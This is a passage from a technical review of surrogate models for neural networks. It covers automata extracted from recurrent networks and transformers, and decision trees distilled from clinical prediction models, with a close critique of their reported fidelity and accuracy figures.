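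Balanced parentheses mixed with letters were a harder test, because a finite automaton can track nesting only to a fixed depth. Each new counterexample extended the automaton by one level of nesting, and in 400 seconds it reached depth 8, with 99.98% fidelity on the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead of the second automaton, the extracted automaton reached depth 2 for a GRU and depth 3 for an LSTM. Clustering the hidden states with k-means gave automata that were almost correct to depth 3 but accepted some unbalanced strings.

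The GRU was itself imperfect. Although it classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly, extraction found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Weiss and colleagues found similar errors in three networks that had scored 100% on both training and test data:

| Task | A string the network wrongly accepts | Last automaton within 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net (no @ sign) | 134 states |
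| Lists in the JSON data format | [S, (no closing bracket) | 441 states |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | aca11 (no 2, 3, 4 or 5) | 118 states |

The test sets had 2,000 strings each. The invalid email addresses were valid ones with a few characters changed, as in the training data, so the test set had the same gaps as the training set. Random sampling found no errors in the email network in 400 seconds, while extraction found the first within about five.

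The automata were much less useful than the counterexamples. The one for email addresses did little better than chance at matching its network on the training strings. The other two matched their networks on all the training strings, but few people could understand a table of 441 states. Stopping early can also mislead. In the third case, L\* proposed a correct automaton for the task after 9.5 seconds, but it took another 85 seconds of searching to discover that the network had learned something else.

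### Networks that output numbers

Unlike an automaton that only accepts or rejects, a weighted automaton can copy a network that returns a number, such as a probability. It keeps a list of numbers, one for each state, and for each symbol it reads, it multiplies the list by that symbol's matrix. Its output is a weighted sum of the final list. Weighted automata can compute any probability that a hidden Markov model can, and they are more general because their weights can be negative.

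Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, extract them with the help of the Hankel matrix. Its rows are beginnings of strings, its columns are endings, and each entry is the network's output for the combined string. Suppose a network returns the number of 1s in a string:

| Beginning | Empty ending | Ending 1 | Ending 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
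| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first, and every later row is also a linear combination of the first two, so the matrix has rank 2. By a theorem from the 1970s, a weighted automaton can exactly compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest number of states the automaton can have. In L\*, a string needs a new state if its row differs from every existing row, whereas in a weighted automaton it needs one only if its row isn't a weighted sum of existing rows.

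The full matrix is infinite, so Ayache and colleagues work with a finite block:

1. Choose several hundred beginnings and endings.
2. Run the network on every combination to fill the block H. For each symbol σ, fill a second block H_σ with σ inserted between the beginning and the ending.
3. Approximate H by a product PS of rank r, using singular value decomposition and dropping the smallest components.
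4. Compute the matrix for each symbol as P⁺H_σS⁺, where ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which extends the idea of an inverse to matrices that have none. Similar formulas give the starting and final weights.

In the counting example, a block whose beginnings and endings are only the empty string and 1 is enough. One exact factorisation gives an automaton that starts with the pair (0, 1), replaces (a, b) with (b, 2b − a) whenever it reads a 1, and outputs the first number. After three 1s the pair is (3, 4), so the output is 3. The count is correct for strings of any length, although the calculation used no string with more than three 1s.

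Few readers would recognise this as counting, though they would easily see it in an equivalent automaton that carries (1, n) and replaces n with n + 1. Every weighted automaton has infinitely many such equivalents, and the factorisation produces one without regard to readability.

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on GRUs trained on 48 artificial problems, with 4 to 23 symbols and 6 to 73 states, and on two real datasets. The automaton's perplexity was close to the network's on all but two of the artificial problems. They also scored the automaton's ranking of the five most likely next symbols, with 1 meaning that it ranked them as well as the network did. This score was above 0.8 on about 70% of the problems but as low as 0.44 on one.

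These results are somewhat optimistic because the best of many ranks and block sizes was chosen separately for each problem on the evaluation data. The automata also gave some strings negative probabilities. On one problem this happened for 41% of the test strings, and Ayache and colleagues replaced each negative value with 10⁻³⁰. The automaton's perplexity on that problem was almost identical to the network's, because the formula gives very little weight to improbable strings, but its score for next symbols was only 0.57.

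A second-order recurrent network is exactly equivalent to a weighted automaton if it applies no nonlinear function and each input is a vector with a single 1 marking the symbol. In a second-order network, each new hidden value is a weighted sum of products of one input entry and one entry of the old hidden state. Under these conditions, the update reduces to multiplying the hidden state by a matrix specific to the current symbol, as a weighted automaton does. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove the equivalence in both directions, with n hidden units corresponding to n states. The theorem doesn't cover GRUs and LSTMs because they are nonlinear, and a weighted automaton generally only approximates them.

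### Regression and larger alphabets

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) extend L\* to weighted automata in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*. To answer equivalence queries, they fit a regression that predicts the automaton's state, a list of numbers, from the network's hidden state. The search for counterexamples can then skip strings that lead to regions it has already explored. A string counts as a counterexample if the network's and automaton's outputs differ by at least 0.05.

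They trained LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1, then extracted automata from the LSTMs, with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Symbols | States in the original | Mean squared error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.00024 | 338 s |
| 6 | 10 | 0.00025 | 1,302 s |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00045 | 5,311 s |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00038 | 7,799 s |
| 15 | 10 | 0.00055 | 10,000 s |

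An error of 0.0005 means the outputs typically differ by about 0.02. Going from 4 to 10 symbols multiplied the time by 16, while doubling the number of states at 10 symbols increased it by about half. The extracted automata had up to a few times as many states as the originals, but ran about 1,300 times faster than the LSTMs.

The regression made little difference in this experiment, since a plain search through short strings did equally well in about the same time. The regression helped when the training data excluded certain patterns, because the plain search then spends time on strings unlike any in the training data, where the network's behavior is erratic and not useful for building the automaton.

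Large alphabets are a problem for any method like L\*, because the table must include every known state followed by every symbol. For 10 states, the table has 40 rows with 3 symbols, 390 with the 38 characters of the email task, and about 500,000 with a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs no table. It works from recorded sequences and merges two states only if the network's corresponding hidden states are close together. It can handle infinite alphabets, such as inputs that are lists of real numbers.

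### Probabilistic automata from language models

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extract a probabilistic automaton from networks that predict the next symbol. It moves between states like an ordinary deterministic automaton, and each state stores a probability for every possible next symbol. General weighted automata are harder to read because several states can be active at once and weights can be negative.

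A network's probabilities almost never repeat exactly, so the algorithm treats two rows of the observation table as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. Two rows can then both match a third without matching each other. For example, a probability of 0.18 is within 0.1 of both 0.10 and 0.26, but those two differ by 0.16. The algorithm therefore splits groups of rows until every pair within a group matches.

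On three artificial languages that require unlimited memory, with 4 to 9 states, the method recovered the exact structure in 15 to 73 seconds. Results on problems from SPiCe, a sequence-prediction contest, were mixed. An n-gram model, which predicts from the last few symbols alone, served as one comparison. The table gives fidelity, the share of positions at which the surrogate and the LSTM had the same most likely next symbol:

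| Problem | Symbols | Extracted automaton | Spectral method | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1 (artificial) | 20 | 90.7% | 68.1% | 66.3% |
| SPiCe 2 (artificial) | 10 | 92.0% | 73.7% | 72.2% |
| SPiCe 4 (English verbs) | 33 | 69.9% | 54.7% | 90.1% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 40.7% | 29.5% | 71.5% |

The automaton for English verbs had almost 5,000 states, the maximum allowed, and still did far worse than a table of recent letters. That table is no easier to read, since it has over 180,000 entries. Extraction also depends heavily on the tolerance. On SPiCe 1, the usual value of 0.1 produced a one-state automaton with 62.4% fidelity, and the result in the table required 0.05.

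*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies this approach to GPT-2 under constraints on its output, such as allowing only the k most likely tokens. Some continuations then have probability zero, so the probability of what follows them is undefined. The paper changes the rule for merging states to handle these undefined probabilities.

Researchers have also built automata from the recorded actions of language-model agents. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) links each action to the actions that directly followed it in successful examples. The resulting automata take milliseconds to build and can predict an agent's next step or warn of a likely failure. They summarise the recorded behaviour, and the method never queries the language model about other situations.

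### Transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it passes from one symbol to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene used its activations just before the output layer instead. They extracted Moore machines, which are automata whose states can have labels other than "accept" and "reject". They trained small one-layer transformers three times on each of seven simple languages. For five languages, extraction recovered the correct machine all three times, in 0.3 seconds or less.

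The transformer failed on parity, the even-1s task with the labels reversed. On average, it made its first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of 100-symbol strings it was right only 46% of the time. Yet in two of the three runs, extraction returned the correct two-state machine. Near the end of the long strings, the machines matched the transformer's output only about half the time. The search had stopped before it reached strings long enough to reveal the transformer's errors, so the extracted machines describe the task rather than the network.

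In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene used extraction to explain a failure. They trained transformers only on valid strings, as some earlier studies had done. For the language of strings made up entirely of 1s, this meant that no training string contained a 0, and the transformer was wrong at each of the last ten positions of the test strings. The extracted machine matched the transformer perfectly and lacked the state that a correct machine enters after reading a 0.

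In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) train a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's outputs and internal representation, then use the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract an automaton from that network.

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's fidelity to the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 (no 000) | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92% | 97% |
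| Tomita 5 (even number of 0s and of 1s) | 53% | 76% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 48% | 69% |
| Parity | 50% | 99.6% |

The fidelity for parity is suspicious because the intermediate recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 50% of strings. A transformer that gave almost every string the same answer would produce this pattern, since a one-state automaton could copy it.

For languages the transformers failed to learn, the automata had around 30 states, although three are enough to test divisibility by 3. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers memorised particular sequences. But L\* adds states for any irregular behavior, whatever its cause, and the recurrent network matched the transformer only 65% of the time on the divisibility task, so some of the states may describe the recurrent network's errors.

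### From automata to programs

Even a correct automaton can be a clumsy description. An automaton that tracks parentheses nested up to 100 deep needs more than 100 states, while a program needs only a counter that adds one at each opening parenthesis and subtracts one at each closing parenthesis.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a system that recovers programs of this kind. MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task and uses an "integer autoencoder" to turn the hidden states into whole numbers, which gives a finite state machine. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the machine's transitions and writes the formula as Python code. For the even-1s task, the machine has two states, 0 and 1, and four transitions. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and an input of 1 switches it to the other state. The formula "new state = (old state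 + input) mod 2" reproduces all four transitions.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, all of which a recurrent network can learn. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 30 by writing programs itself, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Current language models would probably solve many more, but a program written from a task description does not show how a particular trained network performs the task.

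## Evidence from clinical data

Doctors are among the intended readers of surrogate models. Hospital records are a harder test of these models than artificial data because nobody knows the true rule. Most of the clinical evidence comes from intensive care and HIV treatment.

### Boosted trees for children on ventilators

In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015), Che, Purushotham and colleagues used the records of 398 children on ventilators, 80 of whom died. They trained several neural networks and then fitted trees to the networks' predicted probabilities. With yes-no labels, a child with a predicted risk of 0.45 and one with a risk of 0.05 would both count as survivors, but a tree fitted to the probabilities can learn that their risks differ.

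Their main surrogate was a gradient-boosted model, a series of small trees whose outputs add up to the prediction. Each new tree learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree gives a risk of 0.20, the second adds 0.08 and the third subtracts 0.03, the prediction is 0.25. A model with 100 such trees, each three questions deep, would need 300 decisions for one child, so it would fail Lipton's test of simulability even though each tree is easy to read.

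Readers of boosted trees therefore rely on summaries. *Demystifying the Black Box*, a review of predictive models in neurocritical care, lists two that Che and colleagues used, feature importance and partial dependence plots. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

*Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, a 2016 follow-up by Che, Purushotham and Liu, reports that the boosted trees outperformed existing methods at predicting both death and ventilator-free days. However, the 2015 dataset is too small to settle small differences. Che and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so each test group had about 80 children and 16 deaths. An AUC near 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.08 in one such group and about 0.03 over all 398 children. They repeated the procedure five times, but each repeat used the same 80 deaths.

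They also write that clinicians validated the extracted rules. They don't report who the clinicians were, what they saw or what they said.

### Heartbeats

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez tested their LSTM-HMM hybrid on intensive-care recordings from the 2014 PhysioNet challenge, where the task was to detect heartbeats from six signals, including an electrocardiogram. In one version, they trained the models on part of a single patient's recording of 200,000 time points and predicted that patient's later heartbeats. In the other, they trained the models on 15 patients and predicted the heartbeats of five new ones.

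The scores are again average log-likelihoods (closer to zero is better). "Binned" means that the models received each signal as a category instead of a number:

| Model | Same patient | Same patient, binned | New patients | New patients, binned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM, 10 states | −0.34 | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.60 |
| LSTM, 5 dimensions | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| LSTM, 10 dimensions | −0.63 | −0.33 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
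| Hybrid, 5 dimensions | −0.33 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.59 |
| Hybrid, 10 dimensions | −0.33 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.61 |

With unbinned signals from a single patient, the HMM alone did almost as well as the hybrid, so the LSTM added very little. On new patients, all five models scored −0.54, which means they typically gave the correct answer a probability of 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The identical scores may mean that none of the models learned anything useful about new patients. If heartbeats took up about 23% of the time points, a model that ignored the signals and always predicted a 23% chance of a heartbeat would also score −0.54. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez don't give the actual share. They interpreted the hybrid's states only for text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a doctor would recognise anything in the states learned from heartbeats.

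### Sepsis

The largest set of results on intensive care comes from tree regularisation, which penalises a network if the decision tree that mimics it has long paths. Wu and colleagues used data on 11,786 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the public database MIMIC-III. The network received 35 vital signs and laboratory results for each hour, in sequences that averaged 15 hours. It predicted five yes-no outcomes at once: death in hospital, death within 90 days, mechanical ventilation, and two measures of vasopressor use (vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure).

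The reported counts are 7,070 patients for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing, which add up to only 9,133. The first two groups are 60% and 15% of all patients, and the remaining 25% would be 2,947, so 294 is probably 2,947 with its last digit missing, although the 2021 paper repeats 294. A test set of 294 would make the results less precise. If 15% of the patients died, and each patient counted once, an AUC of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.045 with 294 patients and 0.014 with 2,947.

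The appendix gives these results on test data. The APL here is a total over the trees for all five outcomes:

| Model | AUC, death in hospital | AUC, ventilation | Total APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.698 | 0.824 | 32.5 |
| Standalone tree | 0.702 | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| GRU, 5 units, no tree penalty | 0.736 | 0.880 | 45.4 |
| GRU, 30 units, no tree penalty | 0.760 | 0.893 | 72.9 |
| GRU, 100 units, no tree penalty | 0.733 | 0.878 | 94.2 |
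| GRU, 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.736 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.723 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 8,000 | 0.530 | 0.503 | 13.4 |

A moderate penalty helped the 100-unit network. At λ = 70, its paths were a third shorter and its AUC was slightly higher. At λ = 2,000, it still predicted death better than the standalone tree, with a much lower total APL. But at λ = 5,000, it was worse than logistic regression on all five outcomes.

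The table also shows that, on these data, a smaller network worked better than a large one trained to imitate a small tree. A GRU with five units and no tree penalty had a lower total APL than the 100-unit network at λ = 2,000, and a higher AUC on all five outcomes. Wu and colleagues' plots for sepsis leave out this GRU because they compare penalties only on the 100-unit network.

### Totals and single outcomes

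The results look much better in the same paper's plots, where tree regularisation raises the AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 over other penalties at path lengths of 2 to 10. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the plots show the path length for one outcome, while the table gives the sum for five. The totals of 48.2 and 26.1 are equivalent to averages of 9.6 and 5.2 decisions per outcome. A doctor who only wants to predict death needs only one of the five trees.

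Wu and colleagues sometimes mix path lengths for a single outcome with totals across all five. They say that a GRU combined with an HMM needs a path length of only 28 to reach an AUC of 0.88 for ventilation, while the GRU alone needs 60. These numbers match the five-outcome totals in the table (27.8 and 61.0), whereas the hybrid's plot for ventilation ends at about 10. As in the artificial task, the hybrid's path length also leaves out the HMM.

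The units don't explain everything. Wu and colleagues print four of the five trees for λ = 2,000, with the number of patient-hours at every node, so anyone can work out their path lengths:

| Outcome | Decision nodes | APL |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 13 | 3.1 |
| Death within 90 days | 8 | 2.3 |
| Ventilation | 7 | 1.8 |
| Highest vasopressor dose | 4 | 1.2 |

These add up to 8.4, so to reach the total of 48.2 the missing fifth tree would need an APL of about 40, which is very unlikely. The discrepancy may come from the minimum leaf size, which the 2017 appendix gives as 5 in one place and 1,000 in another. Every leaf in the printed trees has at least 1,000 patient-hours. If the table's trees had much smaller leaves, their paths would be longer. The table's AUCs would then belong to networks that the small printed trees copy less closely than the table's trees do.

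### The sepsis trees and their reviewer

Wu and colleagues showed an expert on sepsis treatment the trees for ventilation and for death in hospital. He said the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing, and so decide whether to trust them. He found it sensible that the ventilation tree used the oxygen content of the inhaled air, the respiratory rate, and the carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood, because all reflect how well a patient is breathing.

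The decision tree for mortality unexpectedly predicted death for some young patients without organ failure and survival for others who had it. These predictions led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the data had affected training.

The printed labels suggest another explanation. This is the ventilation tree, with the last few questions left out:

```
coma score below 14?
|-- yes: OFF (67,874 patient-hours)
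|-- no:  inhaled oxygen <= 37%?
         |-- yes: blood CO2 <= 31?
         |        |-- yes: ON  (12,674)
         |        |-- no:  OFF (1,037)
         |-- no:  inhaled oxygen <= 47%?
                  |-- yes: three more questions (7,019)
                  |-- no:  OFF (12,248)
```

The coma score runs from 3 to 15, where 15 means fully alert. According to these labels, no patient with reduced consciousness is on a ventilator, while most alert patients who need little extra oxygen are. This is backwards, but it makes sense if "on" and "off" are swapped. The other trees have the same problem. As printed, they show the network predicting death within 90 days for 94% of patient-hours and the vasopressor outcome for 98%.

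The tree for death in hospital also makes more sense with the labels swapped. As printed, it predicts that patients under 64 will die if they have good kidney function and enough platelets, but survive if their blood test indicates severe kidney trouble. That is very close to what puzzled the expert. But with the labels swapped, the network would predict death in hospital for 65% of patient-hours and death within 90 days for only 6%, which is also odd.

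The expert may instead have seen trees with correct labels, and the mistake may have come later. Either way, his comments on the ventilation tree were about which measurements it used. A reader can approve of a list of measurements without noticing that the predictions run in the wrong direction, so this kind of approval is weak evidence that a tree is right. The surprising tree for death did prompt a closer look, which is what a readable surrogate is for, but the tree alone couldn't show whether the fault lay in the data, the network or the labels.

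### HIV treatment

The EuResist database covers 53,236 patients with HIV. Wu and colleagues divided each patient's history into steps of four to six months, with an average of 14 steps per patient and 40 features at each step, including blood counts and viral load (the amount of virus in the blood). The network predicted 15 yes-no outcomes. They used 37,618 patients for training, 7,986 for testing and 7,632 for validation.

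The table gives the AUC for four of the outcomes. CD4 cells are immune cells that HIV destroys, and a count of 200 or below indicates AIDS. "Adherence" means predicting which patients will have trouble taking their drugs as directed:

| Model | Adherence | Death | CD4 ≤ 200 | Therapy success | Total APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.574 | 0.609 | 38.9 |
| Standalone tree | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.594 | 0.629 | 62.2 |
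| GRU, 75 units | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.712 | 0.749 | 64.9 |
| GRU, 100 units | 0.734 | 0.822 | 0.698 | 0.724 | 67.2 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.749 | 0.821 | 0.741 | 0.706 | 69.0 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.703 | 0.817 | 0.634 | 0.663 | 49.8 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.758 | 0.614 | 0.635 | 23.9 |
| GRU-HMM, no tree penalty | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 97.9 |
| GRU-HMM, λ = 1,000 | 0.738 | 0.895 | 0.874 | 0.788 | 48.2 |
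| GRU-HMM, λ = 4,000 | 0.724 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.803 | 14.9 |

Tree regularisation did better here than on sepsis. At λ = 5,000, the GRU was about as good as the standalone tree at predicting death, CD4 count and therapy success, with less than half the tree's total APL. It was worse at predicting adherence. A very small GRU was no substitute this time, since one with five units reached an AUC of only 0.681 for death.

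Some AUCs rise under regularisation. For the plain GRU, the rise in the CD4 column at λ = 70 is modest and could reflect less overfitting. The rises for the GRU-HMM are much larger, and the one in the CD4 column is probably an error. Five values in that column match the sepsis table's values for ventilation at the same λ to four decimal places. For example, both tables give 0.8914 at λ = 50 and 0.8739 at λ = 1,000. Different diseases and outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same five numbers, so someone may have copied a column from one table into the other.

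The rise for death, from 0.768 to 0.895, has no such explanation. It is a surprisingly large effect for a penalty, and the table gives only one value per setting, with no margin of error.

In the plots for single outcomes, tree regularisation achieved an AUC for CD4 count 0.03 to 0.15 higher than other methods at path lengths of 10 to 15. For adherence, the gain was 0.03 to 0.05 at path lengths of 19 to 25, and every method did poorly with shorter paths. These paths are long by the standard Wu and colleagues later set, that a person can manage a path length of at most around 10.

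The adherence tree that Wu and colleagues print has only seven decision nodes and an average path length (APL) of 3.1. It splits on viral load, the number of earlier treatments, CD4 count, age, sex and drug injection. Their clinical collaborators confirmed that viral load and the number of earlier treatments are useful predictors. They also cite studies in which patients with higher initial viral loads got worse faster. Such patients often need several drug combinations, which makes it harder to take every dose.

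This supports the choice of features more than it supports the tree. Two of the tree's leaves have similarly lopsided counts (146 to 3,524 and 2,279 to 9,799) but opposite labels. Another leaf contains two thirds of the inputs, split 56% to 44%. If the counts are the network's predictions, the best labels for these leaves would match the network on only 64% of the inputs. If the counts are actual outcomes, they don't show how closely the tree copies the network.

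### Fidelity on both datasets

Wu and colleagues measured fidelity on test data for networks with 50 GRU units:

| Sepsis outcome | Fidelity | HIV outcome | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 81% | CD4 ≤ 200 | 84% |
| Death within 90 days | 88% | Therapy success | 88% |
| Ventilation | 90% | Poor adherence | 90% |
| Median vasopressor dose | 92% | Death | 93% |
| Highest vasopressor dose | 93% | Onset of AIDS | 93% |

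The tree and the network agree on death in hospital in only 81% of cases, although this is probably the prediction a doctor would most want to check. The printed tree for the same outcome agrees with its network on 97.6% of the training hours. That network is larger and its regularisation strength may differ, so the gap between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of new patients, but it does show why fidelity should be measured on test data as well as training data.

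High agreement between a tree and its network can also be easy to reach. The network that the printed vasopressor tree approximates makes the same prediction for 98% of patient-hours, so a tree with no splits that always gave that prediction would match the network 98% of the time.

### Separate trees for groups of patients

In the regional experiments, Wu and colleagues used feed-forward networks and divided the patients in two ways that intensive-care physicians suggested. One split patients by SOFA score, a summary of organ failure, into low, middle and high groups, with borders one standard deviation below and above the mean. The other split them by care unit: medical, surgical, trauma surgery, cardiac or cardiac surgery. The outcomes were treatment with vasopressors, sedation, ventilation and renal therapy.

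Medical experts suggested four groups for HIV, based on the number of CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood at the start of treatment: below 200, 200 to 300, 300 to 500, and above 500.

The plots show results from three runs at each regularisation strength, and in every plot regional regularisation gives the highest AUC over some range of path lengths. When networks were regularised with a single tree for all patients, some stayed almost as complicated as an unregularised network, and others lost accuracy but still had long paths. The regional trees had an average fidelity of 90.0% on the intensive care data and 89.7% on the HIV data.

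The intensive-care plots cover path lengths from 0 to about 14, which a person can mostly follow. The HIV plots are less encouraging. They start at a path length of about 10 for death and about 14 for adherence. For the onset of AIDS, the paths are only 4 to 6 decisions long, but all AUCs lie between roughly 0.55 and 0.59, so no method predicted this outcome much better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues show some very short trees for single patient groups. In the high-SOFA group, the ventilation tree has only one split, and it predicts ventilation if the coma score is below 13 and no ventilation otherwise. The tree for the low-SOFA group doesn't use the coma score. It splits first on whether the patient inhales more than 40% oxygen, and then on whether blood oxygen saturation is above 98%. A single tree for all patients would need extra splits to separate these two rules.

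Using such trees to plan treatment is a problem because the task was to detect, from a patient's current measurements, whether the patient was already receiving the treatment. Sedatives lower the coma score, and hospital staff set the oxygen level on a ventilator, so the network may recognise a treatment from these signs. The tree can still describe the network correctly, but a doctor can't use it to decide which patients need a ventilator next.

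### Extracted trees and ordinary trees

Wu and colleagues tested whether a network is needed to produce a tree that doctors can read. For predicting vasopressor use, they compared trees extracted from regularised networks with trees that CART learned directly from the patient data. At the same path length, the extracted trees usually had a higher AUC, especially for path lengths in the middle of the range from 0 to 10. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN had shown a similar advantage over ordinary trees.

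The extracted trees were noticeably less accurate than the networks they approximated when regularisation was weak, but performed about as well when it was strong. The comparison covers one outcome on one dataset.

An HIV specialist also compared two trees for a high-risk group of patients, one from the regionally regularised network and one from CART-style training on that group's data alone. He preferred the network's tree because its questions contained more genetic information about the virus, which helps doctors work out which drugs it will resist.

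### Reviews of the regional trees

An intensive-care specialist read nine trees, which covered the three SOFA groups. He liked the grouping because it matched how he already categorized patients, including those unlikely to need any treatment. He confirmed that the coma score should be a key factor for ventilation. He also thought the vasopressor trees correctly separated patients who would probably get these drugs from those who would get something else, such as fluids when urine output is low.

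He then asked whether oxygen could appear nearer the top of the ventilation tree, so that he could see its effect more clearly. He also noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation looked alike, pointed out that the two treatments go together, and suggested defining new groups by both SOFA score and ventilation. These comments are more informative than general approval, because he could hardly have made them without understanding the trees. But Wu and colleagues don't report retraining the network with his groups, so it is unknown whether his suggestions would have improved it.

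The HIV specialist manually examined the trees for predicting death and confirmed that higher viral loads go with a higher risk. He also noted that the trees for patients with weaker immunity contained more drugs, which fits medical practice because these patients need more aggressive treatment. The printed trees match this observation if their labels refer to the level of immunity, since the tree for the lowest level has three questions about past drugs, the middle one has two and the highest has one.

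The printed HIV trees have at most five questions on any patient's path, while the networks in the plot for death had average path lengths of 10 to 22. The trees that the specialist confirmed he could follow were therefore considerably smaller than those in the plots.

These reviews are the opinions of a few experts, and none was a controlled test. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often doctors predicted the network's output correctly, how long they took, or whether the trees improved their decisions. They also didn't insert errors to see whether doctors would find them. The papers don't name the reviewers, and doctors who collaborated on the project helped choose the patient groups, so the reviewers may not have been independent.

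### Cancer, and tests outside one hospital

Researchers have also extracted rules from networks in oncology. *REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) extracts rules from a deep network and combines them with rules from other models, such as tree-based ones, so that a doctor can check one set of rules instead of comparing two kinds of model. *Interpretable Data Analysis for Bench-to-Bedside Research* reports two cancer case studies in which the method produced accurate and comprehensible rules.

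Doctors can check extracted rules only if there are few enough of them. For one of the breast cancer tasks, DeepRED extracted thousands of rules, which no doctor would check, while ECLAIRE extracted a few dozen, which a doctor could feasibly check.

Much recent work on intensive care trains tree models directly on patient outcomes instead of building surrogates of networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (2026) used vital signs from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care, and its three kinds of boosted trees reached AUCs between 0.798 and 0.803. These models are too large to follow by hand and still need a separate method to explain them. The AUCs aren't comparable with those for sepsis, because the patients and the inputs differ.

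Hospitals also differ in their patients and routines, so a model may fail at a new one. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) tested a model for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on MIMIC-III records from a different period, and the model still performed well. However, both sets of records came from the same academic centre, and the paper recommends tests at several hospitals. Wu and colleagues' sepsis results have a narrower basis, because their training and test patients came from the same database. A surrogate needs a separate check at a new hospital, because a change in patients can alter how well it agrees with the network even if the network remains accurate.

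Doctors can also take part before a model is finished. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days (*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*). It learns a separate risk function for each of its parts, so a doctor can inspect them one at a time. The researchers note that few healthcare studies both evaluate models of this kind and have clinicians inspect the trained model.

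## What fidelity scores miss

A tree's fidelity to a network can't stand in for its accuracy, because a tree with 90% fidelity can be up to 10 percentage points more or less accurate than the network. Suppose a network makes yes-no predictions for 100 patients and gets 85 right, and a tree agrees with it on 90 of them. For each of the other 10 patients, exactly one of the two models is right. If it is always the network, the tree gets 75 patients right, and if it is always the tree, the tree gets 95 right. If the disagreements are unrelated to the network's mistakes, the tree gets about 78 right.

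As with the vasopressor tree, high fidelity is easy to reach when a network nearly always makes the same prediction. If a network flags 50 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, a tree with no questions that calls everybody low-risk has a fidelity of 95%. A better tree might also flag 50 patients, 30 of them the same ones. It disagrees with the network on 40 patients, so its fidelity is 96%, yet it misses 40% of the patients the network flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance alone would produce:

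κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each flag a random 5% of patients agree 90.5% of the time. The better tree's kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58. The tree with no questions has a kappa of 0.

A single score can hide poor fidelity at one leaf, just as it can in one region. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines fidelity separately for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the original model makes the same prediction as the tree for inputs that end there. If the hospital's three-node tree has a fidelity of 94% on 100 new patients, it disagrees with the network on six of them. If all six are among the 12 patients over 80 who breathe slowly, the fidelity at that leaf is 50%, which is no better than chance.

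An estimate from 12 patients is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. But measuring fidelity doesn't require knowing what happened to the patients, so the hospital can run both models on as many old records as it has. It can also measure fidelity separately for each ward or age group.

### New kinds of input

Fidelity measured on test data applies only to similar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens on other inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting, and tested whether the transformers predicted the right closing bracket.

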